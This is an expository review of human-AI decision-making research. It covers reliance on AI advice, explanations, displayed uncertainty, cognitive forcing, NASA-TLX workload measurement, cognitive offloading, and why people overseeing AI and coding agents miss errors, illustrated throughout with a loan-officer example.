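In the logic-puzzle experiment by He and colleagues, participants who overestimated how many of the first six puzzles they had solved switched to the AI's answer in 32% of disagreements, compared with 53% for those who estimated their scores correctly. Their final accuracy was also lower, at 45% compared with 61%. The researchers connect this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill to overestimate their ability.

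As with the underestimators described earlier, luck can produce part of this pattern, because bad luck both lowers a person's score and makes them an overestimator.

He and colleagues then tried to correct people's self-assessments with a four-puzzle tutorial that showed the right answer and explained why a wrong choice was wrong. Among the 87 people who had misjudged their scores and received the tutorial, the average misjudgment fell from 1.67 puzzles to 1.14. Accuracy rose from 46% to 51% among those who had overestimated their scores, but fell from 73% to 55% among those who had underestimated them.

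The researchers suggest that the tutorial made the underestimators feel superior to the AI. Chance could also explain the changes in both groups, because people selected for unusually bad or good scores tend to score closer to the average on the next six puzzles, with or without a tutorial. Comparing everyone assigned to the tutorial with everyone who wasn't avoids this problem, and that comparison showed no significant effect on reliance or accuracy.

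People can also overestimate how closely they supervise the AI. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals at a large technology company use a coding agent for a data-science task. Participants had 30 minutes to build a model predicting which employees would leave, but the data did not record who had left, so they needed a substitute measure. Without guidance, the agent built one from the same data it then used to make predictions, so the model's apparent accuracy of about 90% did not show that it could predict who would leave.

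Fifteen people produced a trained model, and 11 of those models had this flaw. None of the 11 people who produced them noticed it, although four had relatively high expertise in data science.

Expertise helped people understand what the agent had done. Experts scored 51% on questions about their own model, compared with 22% for novices, but three of the eight experts scored zero. One of those three had given the whole job to several agents and said, "I don't verify thousands of lines of code."

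Participants had also rated, on a five-step scale, how involved they usually are when working with AI. Seven of the 12 novices were less involved than they had said, and none was more involved. The experts' ratings were about right on average. The mismatch may be partly due to the unfamiliar task, since the ratings described people's usual work. Participants who had reported more trust in AI were much more confident in their results (a correlation of 0.68), but their work was not measurably better. The study had only 20 participants, who rated their own expertise, so these patterns should be tested in a larger study.

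### Explanations

The usual remedy for poor reliance is to give people more information about each recommendation. To test whether this works, researchers have to distinguish people getting better at telling correct recommendations from incorrect ones from people simply changing how often they follow the AI. The loan officer in the earlier example switched to the AI's answer in 60% of the disagreements where the AI was right and 40% of those where it was wrong. If explanations raised these rates to 80% and 60%, the officer would rely on the AI more but be no more selective. The officer would have become more selective if the rates had changed to 70% and 30%.

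The experiment with law school admission questions that Guo and colleagues reanalysed comes from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020). In the same paper, Bansal and colleagues tested explanations by having people classify beer and book reviews as positive or negative. There were about 100 people in each condition. The AI was right only 84% of the time, so a bonus for scoring above 90% on the reviews gave people a reason not to copy it.

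On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone and 89% when they saw the AI's recommendation with a confidence score. Accuracy was 88% when the words behind the recommendation were highlighted. Highlighting evidence for both answers did no better, and neither did having a person choose the highlights. As on the admission questions, explaining only the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The explanations mainly made people rely on the AI more. In a pilot study, people were also confused when the highlighted words didn't seem to fit the AI's behaviour.

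Schemmer and colleagues got a somewhat better result in their experiment with fake hotel reviews. Highlighted words raised the rate of switching to correct advice (RAIR) from 29.6% to 38.9%. The rate of keeping correct first answers (RSR) fell by about two points, which could be due to chance. Accuracy rose by 2.5 points after people saw advice with highlights and fell by 1.6 points after they saw advice without them.

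The AI was wrong on half of these reviews, so following it more often would not have raised accuracy. The result is therefore some evidence that the highlights helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice, but it is weak because the increase in RAIR was only just significant and final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. The highlights' effect on people's confidence is also unclear. According to the paper's text, they raised it more than plain advice did, but the published averages show the opposite.

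Language models can explain any answer fluently, including a wrong one. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which a language model's explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. Sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and, according to *PaperTrail* (2026), supported appropriate reliance when the model was right. They helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, probably by giving them something to check the answer against. But *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites evidence that citations can raise trust even when they barely support the answer.

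Visible inconsistencies in an explanation also made people in Kim and colleagues' experiment rely less on wrong answers. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) points out that people notice whether a model's answers are consistent more than whether they are correct, so this cue doesn't help them catch a wrong answer with a coherent explanation.

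Some explanations have no detectable effect. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people were about as confident in their decisions, and reported relying on the AI about as much, whether they saw an explanation of its verdict, an explanation of its uncertainty, or neither. A back-and-forth conversation might help more than a fixed explanation, but *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reports that conversations improved appropriate reliance in some studies and led people to follow wrong advice in others.

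Who reads the explanation may also matter. In a geography-guessing task, *Examining Interactions Between User Characteristics and Explanation Modalities on Inducing Complementarity* (2025) found that the best form of explanation depended on traits such as openness and experience. The Epistemic Decisions Lab (2026) has developed explanations that highlight information the person is likely to lack. If a loan officer always checks income but tends to forget existing debts, the explanation would highlight the debts.

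### Displayed uncertainty

People can use an AI's confidence scores to decide which recommendations to doubt. In Bansal and colleagues' study, the AI made eight mistakes on each set of 50 reviews, and seven of them were among the 25 reviews on which it was less confident.

But the AI was still right on 18 of those 25 reviews, or 72%. Overruling it when the score is low improves accuracy only if the person is right on more than 72% of those reviews, which may be hard for people too. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones. Seeing the confidence scores did not make their decisions more accurate, because they also struggled where the AI was unsure.

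Language models can also express doubt in words. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* reports that hedging made people less confident and less likely to accept answers, but no more accurate. People's experience of a system's accuracy also affected acceptance more than its stated confidence did. That may be sensible, since a system can be confident and wrong.

Results are also mixed when a display marks individual words or word fragments as uncertain. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, these marks made people agree with the AI more but did not help them find its errors. *PaperTrail* cites an earlier trial in which the marks reduced overreliance but often took up people's time and did not reliably improve appropriate reliance. People might read a few marked words as a warning about the whole answer, or as a sign that the unmarked words are safe.

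Showing uncertainty about the output as a whole is more promising. As described earlier, people who saw it did more of their outside checking when the model was wrong. They were also less confident in their own final answers, which is a drawback if those answers are right. It is still unclear which way of expressing uncertainty helps people most. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) compares percentages, labels and ordinary language because earlier work had not settled this.

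### Second opinions

A second AI can help if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose three AIs each get 80% of yes-or-no loan decisions right. If their errors are independent, a unanimous recommendation is right 98.5% of the time. Now suppose they are all wrong on the same 10% of loans, perhaps because they learned from the same data, and their other errors are independent. Each is still right 80% of the time, but a unanimous recommendation is right only 86% of the time. A loan officer who sees only that the three AIs agree can't tell whether their errors are independent.

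*More Isn't Always Better* tested panels of AIs. With five AIs, people agreed with the panel and switched to its answer most often when it was unanimous. With three, a split made people more likely to keep a correct first answer, but their accuracy after an initial disagreement did not change significantly. People therefore relied on panels more when the AIs agreed, but did not clearly get better at telling good advice from bad. AIs also tend to disagree about harder cases, so comparing split and unanimous panels partly compares hard questions with easy ones.

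An AI checking its own work is even less independent. In the study by Ma and colleagues, one person had agents criticise each other's work and another asked the agent whether its work met all the requirements. Both handed in complete notebooks, but neither noticed that their model was circular. Two cases are too few to show how often such checks fail, but an agent that treats circular data as acceptable when writing code may well do the same when reviewing it.

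### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people have to think before or while they see its advice. The best-known test is *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca and colleagues. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that tasted similar but had fewer carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. The analysis covered 199 people, who each tried two versions of the system.

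In some versions, the recommendation and its explanation appeared immediately, with or without a confidence score. In the forcing versions, people had to answer first, wait 30 seconds for the recommendation, or click a button to see it. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to replace. The last row is calculated from the others, so it is approximate.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
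|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Forcing reduced overreliance by 16 points but lowered accuracy by about five points when the AI was right, so people had become better at telling good advice from bad, not just more sceptical. Their overall accuracy hardly changed because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. When the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people without AI.

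Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how accurate the AI is. If forcing always raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by five when the AI was right, it would improve overall accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than about 21% of the time. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, it would lower overall accuracy by nearly four points. A bank might still want it for its largest loans, where a wrong approval costs far more than a wrong refusal.

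The other drawback is the burden on the user. A 30-second wait on each of 200 loans would take up 100 minutes of an officer's day. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often found the most effective of Buçinca and colleagues' designs frustrating, complex or cumbersome. It also warns that too much disruption can make people perform worse.

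A gentler version gives people only part of an explanation and leaves them to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this with 264 people looking for the shortest path through a network and 210 people correcting spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance in both studies. This result alone doesn't show whether discrimination improved, which also depends on how often people followed correct suggestions. *PaperTrail* describes a similar approach with language models, in which the system withholds the direct answer. This reduced overreliance too, but often took more time and did not reliably improve appropriate reliance.

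Asking people whether they agree with an AI's advice can even make them more willing to delegate to AI. Humr and Canan (2024), in *Intermediate Judgments and Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Supported Decision-Making*, showed 192 people images that a simulated AI had labelled. Some had to say whether they agreed with the AI, while others only acknowledged its advice. Everyone then rated how likely they would be to delegate the decision to AI in future. Those who had given an opinion were consistently more willing to delegate. The AI was right only 48% of the time, but nobody had told the participants this.

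In Buçinca and colleagues' answer-first version, people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, whereas Humr and Canan asked people to judge the AI's answer. Someone who has just clicked "agree" may feel committed to that answer. A bank that wants its loan officers to think harder should therefore be careful about adding an "I agree with this recommendation" box, because it could make them more willing to delegate without making them better at spotting bad loans.

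## Measuring cognitive load

Making people wait for advice, or answer before they see it, can reduce overreliance but also gives them more work. To judge whether the extra work is worthwhile, a bank has to measure cognitive load, the demand a task places on a person's limited attention and working memory. Nobody can observe this demand directly, and most measures are also affected by other things.

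### Load, effort and strain

Suppose a loan officer opens the file of a self-employed applicant with three sources of income and two years of irregular accounts. The task's load depends on how many facts the officer must hold in mind and combine, and how quickly. Effort is how much attention the officer chooses to spend on the file. Strain is how demanding the work feels, which the officer can report afterwards.

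Task difficulty, the effort a person puts in, and the load they report often rise and fall together, but AI can separate them. When an AI recommends approving a file with irregular accounts, the accounts are still hard to assess, but an officer may accept the recommendation after ten seconds and report an easy morning. Another officer may read a simple file three times out of worry and report a hard morning.

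Researchers don't always separate a task's demands from the effort a person puts into it. In *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on mental workload, a concept closely related to cognitive load. Some definitions they found refer to the demands of the task, others to the person's effort, and a few to performance, while most of the highly cited ones combine these. They cite an earlier review that counted 68 definitions. Two papers that report "lower workload" may therefore have found different things.

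### Reading load together with accuracy

Low reported load can mean that the AI took over part of the work or that the person stopped thinking. Suppose two loan officers each review 200 AI recommendations, ten of them wrong, and both rate the work as easy. The first officer catches six of the ten mistakes and the second catches none. If neither overturns a correct recommendation, the first is right on 98% of the loans and the second on 95%.

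The second officer has merely matched the AI, so it is better to compare load with accuracy on the cases the AI gets wrong.

High load is also ambiguous. The officer could be struggling with a badly designed screen or doing a necessary comparison of payslips. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, points out that people sometimes perform well only under an unacceptable workload. She adds that watching for rare events can be extremely demanding because it is so boring. An officer who spends the afternoon monitoring sound approvals may end the day more tired than one who made the decisions.

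### The NASA Task Load Index

The most widely used measure of load is a questionnaire called the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). Hart and Staveland's *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* describes the research behind it, which drew on ratings of ten workload-related factors in 16 experiments, from simple mental tasks to aircraft simulations.

The final version has six scales, and the person rates each one from 0 to 100 after a task. The person then sees all 15 pairs of scales and picks the scale in each pair that contributed more to the workload. A scale's weight is the number of times the person picked it, from 0 to 5. The table shows how a loan officer might rate a morning's work.

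| Scale | What the officer rates | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking the work required | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Physical demand | How much physical activity it required | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | How rushed it was | 50 | 3 | 150 |
| Performance | How well it went, from good (0) to poor (100) | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Effort | How hard the officer had to work | 60 | 4 | 240 |
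| Frustration | How irritated or stressed the officer felt | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Total | | 240 | 15 | 820 |

The raw score is the plain average of the ratings, 240/6 = 40. The weighted score is 820/15, or about 54.7. It is higher because the officer gave the most weight to mental demand and effort, which also had the highest ratings.

According to NASA's manual, the first three scales describe the task's demands and the other three describe how the person interacts with the task. The total therefore mixes the task's demands with the person's effort, strain and opinion of the result.

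That mixture can hide important changes. Suppose a new AI lowers the officer's mental demand from 70 to 40 and effort from 60 to 50, but raises frustration from 20 to 60. The raw score stays at 40, and with the same weights, the weighted score falls to 44.7. Only the separate ratings show that the officer now finds the work less demanding but much more frustrating. For this reason, Hart considers the separate scales one of the index's lasting strengths.

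### Criticisms of the index and replies to them

Many researchers skip the weights to save time. *Weight watchers* examines an odd mathematical property of these weights. People can't say that two scales matter equally, so anyone who chooses consistently gives the six scales weights of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 in some order. The top scale always gets a third of the total weight and the bottom one gets none, even if the person thinks all six matter about equally.

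Hart found 29 studies that compared raw and weighted scores. The raw score was more sensitive to differences between tasks in some studies, less sensitive in others, and equally sensitive in the rest, so Hart suggested that researchers could use either.

Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025), in *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, defend the weights because they show which demands matter to each person. In their online survey, weighting raised one group's average score from 51.8 to 65.3. The group had only seven people, and the result doesn't establish which score is more accurate, but it suggests that researchers shouldn't compare a raw score from one paper with a weighted score from another. The full questionnaire took a median of 156 seconds, compared with 81 for the short one, and people found it more frustrating.

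Even the official descriptions of the weights differ. According to NASA's manual, researchers should collect them after people have tried the task, and ask what made that particular task demanding. In Hart's later article, people choose the weights at the start of a study, based on their personal definition of workload.

The performance scale can be misread because it runs from good to poor, while the others run from low to high. If the officer in the example missed this and marked 70 to mean "good", the weighted score would rise from 54.7 to 60, even though the work was the same. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo recommend keeping the definitions on the screen.

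A deeper criticism is that it is unclear what the total measures. The HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025) notes that the original manual did not report a measure of reliability or a test of whether the six scales fit together as intended. Users have since found that the scales often correlate strongly. Hart replies that they should, because they all measure aspects of the same thing. That is a reasonable defence of the total, but it makes each scale harder to treat as evidence of a separate cause.

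If workload is one real quantity, different measures of it should agree. They often don't, and *What do subjective workload scales really measure?* (Matthews, De Winter and Hancock, 2019) discusses this problem. Babaei and colleagues compared the index with a newer questionnaire on a typical computer task. They found little evidence that the two agreed, or that either was sensitive to the differences designers of computer systems care about.

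Hart defends the NASA-TLX by citing its record. After surveying 550 studies that used or reviewed the index, she concluded that it had reliably detected important differences between tasks for 20 years. But popularity is weak evidence of quality. *Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX* (2014) found no sign that researchers had gradually made the index more valid, and attributed its dominance to a "Matthew effect", in which a tool attracts more users because it is already popular.

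Hart agrees with critics that people's ratings depend on what they were doing just before, and that there is no established score above which workload is too high. A score of 55 therefore means little on its own. The index is more useful for comparing two versions of a system that the same people use for the same work, in random order.

### Other measures of load

Questionnaires rely on people's memory and on how they understand words like "effort". Other measures record behaviour or bodily signals while people work, but factors other than cognitive load can also affect each one.

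| Measure | What it registers | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Single effort rating | A person's overall impression of how hard they worked | Memory, pride, comparison with the previous task |
| Secondary task | Spare attention, judged by performance on a small extra task | Shifting priorities, extra load from the second task |
| Response time | Time between seeing a case and answering | Slow software, interruptions, reading speed, careful checking |
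| Pupil size | Slight widening with mental effort | Light, excitement, tiredness |
| Eye movements | Where a person looks, for how long and in what order | Screen layout, habit, staring without thinking |
| Heart rate | Arousal, often with a faster and steadier beat during mental effort | Movement, talking, caffeine, anxiety |
| Brain recordings | Electrical activity or blood oxygen, which change with demands on working memory | Blinking, muscle tension, head movement |

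A single rating is quick enough to repeat after every case. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo cite earlier research suggesting that it estimates overall workload well. But it doesn't show why a task was hard, and an officer who skimmed a difficult file may truthfully report little effort.

As a secondary task, the bank could play a tone at random moments and have officers press a key when they hear it. If they take 0.4 seconds with one version of the software and 0.6 with another, the second version probably leaves them less attention to spare. But Babaei and colleagues describe an influential theory that people have partly separate resources for seeing and hearing. If so, officers could respond quickly to a tone even while a crowded screen overloads their vision.

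Pupil size can change more from a brighter screen than from a harder decision, so screens must be equally bright for a fair comparison. Eye tracking can show that an officer never looked at the payslips, but it can't show that an officer who did look compared them with the application. Researchers have also begun to record gaze and bodily signals from people who oversee coding agents. None of these signals shows whether the effort helped, so studies also need to measure accuracy, as they must with questionnaires.

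### Errors that people can anticipate

An older experiment shows that the kind of error matters as well as the number. In *Inferring Trust From Users' Behaviours* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2021), 30 people played a video game in which they protected cities from falling missiles. A simple software agent aimed the gun, but players could take over the aiming at any time, and only they could fire.

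Each person played three 90-second rounds without an agent, then three with each of five agents, whose order varied. On their own, the more reliable agents hit about 70% of the missiles and the less reliable ones about 30%. Predictable agents always missed in the same direction, such as above and to the right, while unpredictable ones missed in any direction. A fifth agent aimed perfectly. Daronnat and colleagues measured load with the raw index, on a shorter scale than 0 to 100.

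| Agent | Missiles destroyed | Time the player spent aiming per round | Reported load |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 25.1 s | Not reported |
| Perfect | 98% | 1.0 s | 4.8 |
| Reliable, predictable | 82% | 5.3 s | 9.6 |
| Reliable, unpredictable | 72% | 10.6 s | 11.6 |
| Unreliable, predictable | 60% | 24.2 s | 14.6 |
| Unreliable, unpredictable | 58% | 27.7 s | 15.5 |

With the two reliable agents, players had a lower cognitive load, aimed manually less and got better results when the agent's errors were predictable. They could learn to correct a gun that always pointed too high. Similarly, a loan officer could learn to correct an AI that always counts overtime as permanent income, but would have to check everything if the AI made the same number of mistakes in unpredictable places.

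Performance improved as load fell, so the lower load here seems to reflect useful help. This is harder to judge for the perfect agent. Its players still fired every shot but left nearly all the aiming to the agent, and because it never aimed badly, the experiment can't show whether they would have noticed an error. There is also no load score for playing alone, so we can't tell which agents made the game easier than having no agent.

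### Handing over part of a demanding task

People may also choose their own load by deciding how much to hand over. In *Offloading under cognitive load* (Wahn, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), university students watched 19 identical objects move around a screen for 11 seconds and chose how many targets to track, up to six. They gained a point for each target they identified and lost one for each mistake. They first worked alone, then with a computer partner that tracked whatever targets they left and never made a mistake.

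In the first experiment, 26 students knew nothing about the computer's ability. In the second, the researchers told another 26 that it was flawless.

| | Targets tracked alone | Targets kept with the computer | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability unknown | 3.42 | 2.68 | 94% | 97% |
| Told it was flawless | 3.35 | 2.19 | 93% | 97% |

The accuracy figures cover only the targets the students tracked themselves. Wahn and colleagues take the improvement as a sign that handing over targets reduced cognitive load. This is plausible, but they did not measure load directly. Everyone worked alone first, so tiredness could have made people keep fewer targets later. The researchers checked data from an earlier experiment with the same task and found no such decline over 100 rounds.

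The second experiment is more surprising, because students who knew that the computer was perfect still kept about two targets. At 97% accuracy, a student tracking 2.19 targets lost only about 0.13 points per round compared with handing over everything, but the extra effort did nothing to improve the score. People evidently don't always want the lowest possible load. Wahn and colleagues suggest that the students wanted to avoid boredom or felt that they ought to do the task they had come to do.

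### Easier explanations without better diagnoses

*Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the layout of an AI's explanation affects cognitive load and accuracy. Twenty-two clinicians diagnosed lung conditions with a conversational AI that explained its reasoning as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. The AI made few mistakes in half of the experiment and more in the other half.

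Every clinician worked through all eight combinations, with five patients in each. For each patient, they had up to 90 seconds to read the case, then saw the AI's diagnosis and explanation and chose one of three answers. They filled in the NASA index after every five patients.

| Explanation | Correct diagnoses | Time per case | Reported load | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 97.3% | 93.0 s | 6.87 | 4.05 |
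| Table | 96.8% | 88.2 s | 7.34 | 3.02 |
| Highlighted text | 96.4% | 91.7 s | 7.92 | 4.17 |
| Flowchart | 95.5% | 105.7 s | 8.35 | 3.53 |

The format clearly affected reported load but had no detectable effect on accuracy. Because Chu and colleagues measured both, they could tell that some formats were more tiring to use without inferring that the decision tree improved diagnosis.

However, accuracy had almost no room to improve. Each format covered 220 diagnoses, so the gap between the best and worst was about four patients. Harder cases might have revealed a difference. Chu and colleagues also don't report how often the AI was wrong, or how accurate the clinicians were when it was. Without those figures, we can't tell whether an easier format helped clinicians check the AI or just made its answer easier to accept.

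The less reliable AI lowered accuracy from 97.5% to 95.5% and added about 14 seconds per case, without a detectable change in reported load. Chu and colleagues suggest that clinicians spent the extra time verifying, but the experiment recorded only the total time. Clinicians using the decision tree took 28 seconds longer with the less reliable AI, while those using the table took only six seconds longer. A bank that tested an explanation only with a very reliable AI could underestimate how long people would need with a worse one.

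The clinicians' preferences didn't match the load scores either. Eight preferred highlighted text, which was familiar and kept the whole case in view, while five preferred the decision tree, though it had the lowest load score.

### The work that AI adds

AI removes some work and adds other work. An officer who writes a memo alone might need 30 minutes. With AI, the officer might spend five minutes explaining what the memo should cover, six judging the draft, 12 verifying its figures against the file and five correcting it. That is 28 minutes, although the AI wrote the draft in seconds. The officer's work is now mostly judging rather than composing, which some people find easier and others more tedious.

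The experiments above show some signs of this extra work. In the missile game, players with unreliable agents spent about as long aiming as they did alone, and they also had to monitor the agent. In the first tracking experiment, 19% of students tried to watch the computer's targets as well as their own, until they realised how accurate the computer was.

A single load score for the whole memo would not show how much effort each part of the work took. NASA's manual allows people to rate segments of a task separately, or to rate them later while watching a replay. In a helicopter simulation and a supervisory-control simulation, ratings from replays closely matched those given at the time. The bank could therefore record an officer's screen, play it back, and collect separate ratings for prompting, judging, verifying and correcting. These ratings would still not capture the after-hours worry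 that Zhang and colleagues found among employees who depended more on AI.

A measure of cognitive load also has to account for the checks that people skip. If the officer skips the 12 minutes of verification, the memo takes 16 minutes and the load score probably falls, even though the AI is no more helpful and any wrong figures are still in the memo.

### Dependent and autonomous offloading

In psychology, cognitive offloading means using something outside the head, such as a written list, a calculator or an AI, to reduce the mental demands of a task. Two papers from 2026 try to distinguish offloading that replaces a person's thinking from offloading that supports it.

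In *Not all cognitive offloading is equal*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish dependent from autonomous offloading. In dependent offloading, a person has the AI produce the complete answer and accepts it with little evaluation. In autonomous offloading, the person uses the AI's suggestions as a starting point and compares them with their own reasoning. An officer could do either with the same AI and the same file.

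The researchers surveyed 589 people in three rounds, two weeks apart. Most were Chinese university students, and 73 were early in their careers. Four questions measured each kind of offloading. The two scores were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.08), so the same person may well hand routine letters over to AI completely and use it to challenge their thinking on hard decisions.

| Correlation with | Dependent offloading | Autonomous offloading |
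|---|---|---|
| Faster, easier work (two weeks later) | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Interest in thinking problems through (two weeks later) | −0.19 | 0.29 |
| Confidence in doing similar tasks without AI (four weeks later) | −0.23 | 0.20 |
| Confidence in one's own judgment (four weeks later) | −0.30 | 0.14 |

The first row matters most for measuring load. Both kinds of offloading were equally associated with feeling that AI made work faster and less effortful, so asking people how easy the work felt would not distinguish between them. The other rows suggest that the difference may appear later, in how people feel about working without AI.

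These correlations don't establish that dependent offloading weakens anyone's ability. Zhu, Li and colleagues did not measure people's motivation or confidence in the first round, and people who already doubt themselves may be more inclined to let AI do everything. The researchers also asked people for opinions of their own abilities but did not test those abilities.

*Metacognitive disengagement and knowledge innovation quality in human–AI collaboration* (Xiao, Men and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes handing over mental work from metacognitive disengagement, in which a person plans less, checks their own thinking less and reflects less on the result. The officer described earlier, who delegated 200 loans but still checked some of them, handed over a lot of work without disengaging.

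In one of four experiments, 176 people designed improvements to a public space in a city they knew. The researchers encouraged half of them (the high-delegation group) to use an AI assistant for as much of the work as possible. The other half (the low-delegation group) had to develop the main ideas themselves and could use the AI only to look up facts. Three experts, who did not know which group each design came from, rated the quality of the designs from 1 to 7. The high-delegation group's designs averaged 3.95 and the low-delegation group's averaged 4.78. The high-delegation group also reported more disengagement (5.02 against 3.87).

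This is stronger evidence than the survey because the researchers randomly assigned people to delegate more or less, and outside experts judged the work. But the AI also gave one group detailed answers and the other brief ones, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of delegation. The researchers told the high-delegation group to minimise the effort of thinking from scratch, so some of the disengagement that group reported may be compliance. The assistant worked from templates the researchers prepared, and people who delegated to a better AI might have submitted better designs.

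In another of the experiments, 240 people designed employee benefits for either a small company or a larger one with more constraints. Xiao and colleagues estimated that the disengagement caused by high delegation lowered quality by 0.48 points on the simpler task and 0.87 points on the more complex one. The estimated loss was smaller for people who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly. These estimates are less certain than the comparison between groups, because the researchers assigned people to delegate but not to disengage.

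A more direct test would assign people to use the same AI either for complete answers or as a starting point. Researchers could plant errors in the AI's output, record load at each stage, and later have everyone do a similar task without AI. If both groups reported the same low load but only one caught the errors and could still do the task alone, the load scores would not reflect that important difference.

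## Why monitoring misses errors

A loan officer can feel careful, open dozens of files and still miss a bad loan. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they have checked. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly do to check, such as opening a file or running a test. Effective oversight is whether they find the error and deal with it.

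Most data record either how careful people feel, through questionnaires, or what they click, through software logs. To find out whether people catch errors, a researcher has to know where the errors are, which usually means planting some.

### Watching for rare faults

Bainbridge (1983) made the classic case that people are bad at watching reliable machines in *Ironies of Automation*, which is mainly about factory control rooms. Bainbridge, a psychologist, pointed out that engineers automate a process because a computer controls it better than the operator does, and then ask the operator to make sure the computer is working.

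Earlier experiments showed that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the readings instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks, and operators stop watching a system that has worked well for a long time. One traditional remedy was to make operators log the readings, but Bainbridge argued that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

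She also thought that operators would lose the skills they needed to step in. Someone who spends years only watching a process gets no practice at running it, and the computer usually fails when taking over is especially hard.

Researchers now use "automation complacency" to mean monitoring a system less closely than its risks warrant because it has worked well so far. Checking an accurate system less often can be sensible, so a drop in checking does not by itself show complacency. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Some described deliberately skipping checks on unimportant work, while others realised only later that they had stopped paying attention. One said that when busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly."

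People get very little practice at finding errors that are rare. If a loan officer opens 30 files a day and the AI is wrong on 2% of loans, the officer sees a mistake about every two days. If the AI is wrong on 0.2%, the officer opens 500 files for each mistake, which takes more than three weeks. At that rate, an officer who recognises half of the mistakes finds one in about every 1,000 files.

The half-hour limit doesn't apply directly to this kind of work, because reading a loan file is more engaging than watching a dial. People also miss errors for reasons other than rarity.

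### Programmers who checked and still missed the defect

Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks each. A coding agent wrote the code, and the participants could read it, edit it, run it on their own examples or ask the agent about it. The code had to pass automatic checks before they could hand it in. The instructions warned them that these checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee correct code.

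Each participant did two tasks of each of these types:

| Agent's first version | Automatic checks | How a participant could find the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Pass | There was none |
| Silent defect | Pass | Reading the code closely or testing the right case |
| Visible defect | Fail | A comment next to the failed check explained it |

Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a result. In 34 (79%) of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was almost the same whether or not they had fixed the defect. In the first three tasks, it was 4.3 when they had fixed it and 4.1 when they had not, and in the last three it was 4.2 and 3.9.

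Most of the people who missed a defect had looked for one. The researchers went through the recordings to find where each attempt ended.

| Where the attempt ended | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the example provided | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem, but not the real one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
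| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In one task, the agent wrote code to add up what each member of a club owed, but the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal the error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero but the code would return the full charge. To run that test, a participant first had to think that the code might mishandle refunds.

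The agent's first version was wrong in two-thirds of the tasks, so the programmers didn't lose interest because faults were rare. They did some extra checking in all but six of the 43 misses. Telling them to check more would probably have led them to rerun the same example more often. Asking the agent to check its own code had a similar weakness, because the programmers often let it decide what to look for.

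Skill seems to have mattered more than familiarity with AI. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely used them. If delegating work erodes skill, as Bainbridge feared, people could become worse at checking the longer they delegate. This experiment lasted a single session, so it couldn't test that.

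### Signs of careful checking

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of the extra time went to correcting the defect and testing the new version, so the difference does not show that another five minutes of checking would have caught more defects. Across the six tasks, participants did not reliably fix more defects on the tasks they spent longer on. They spent 8.7 minutes on a scheduling task and only one of 12 fixed its defect, while nine of 12 fixed the refund defect in 6.1 minutes.

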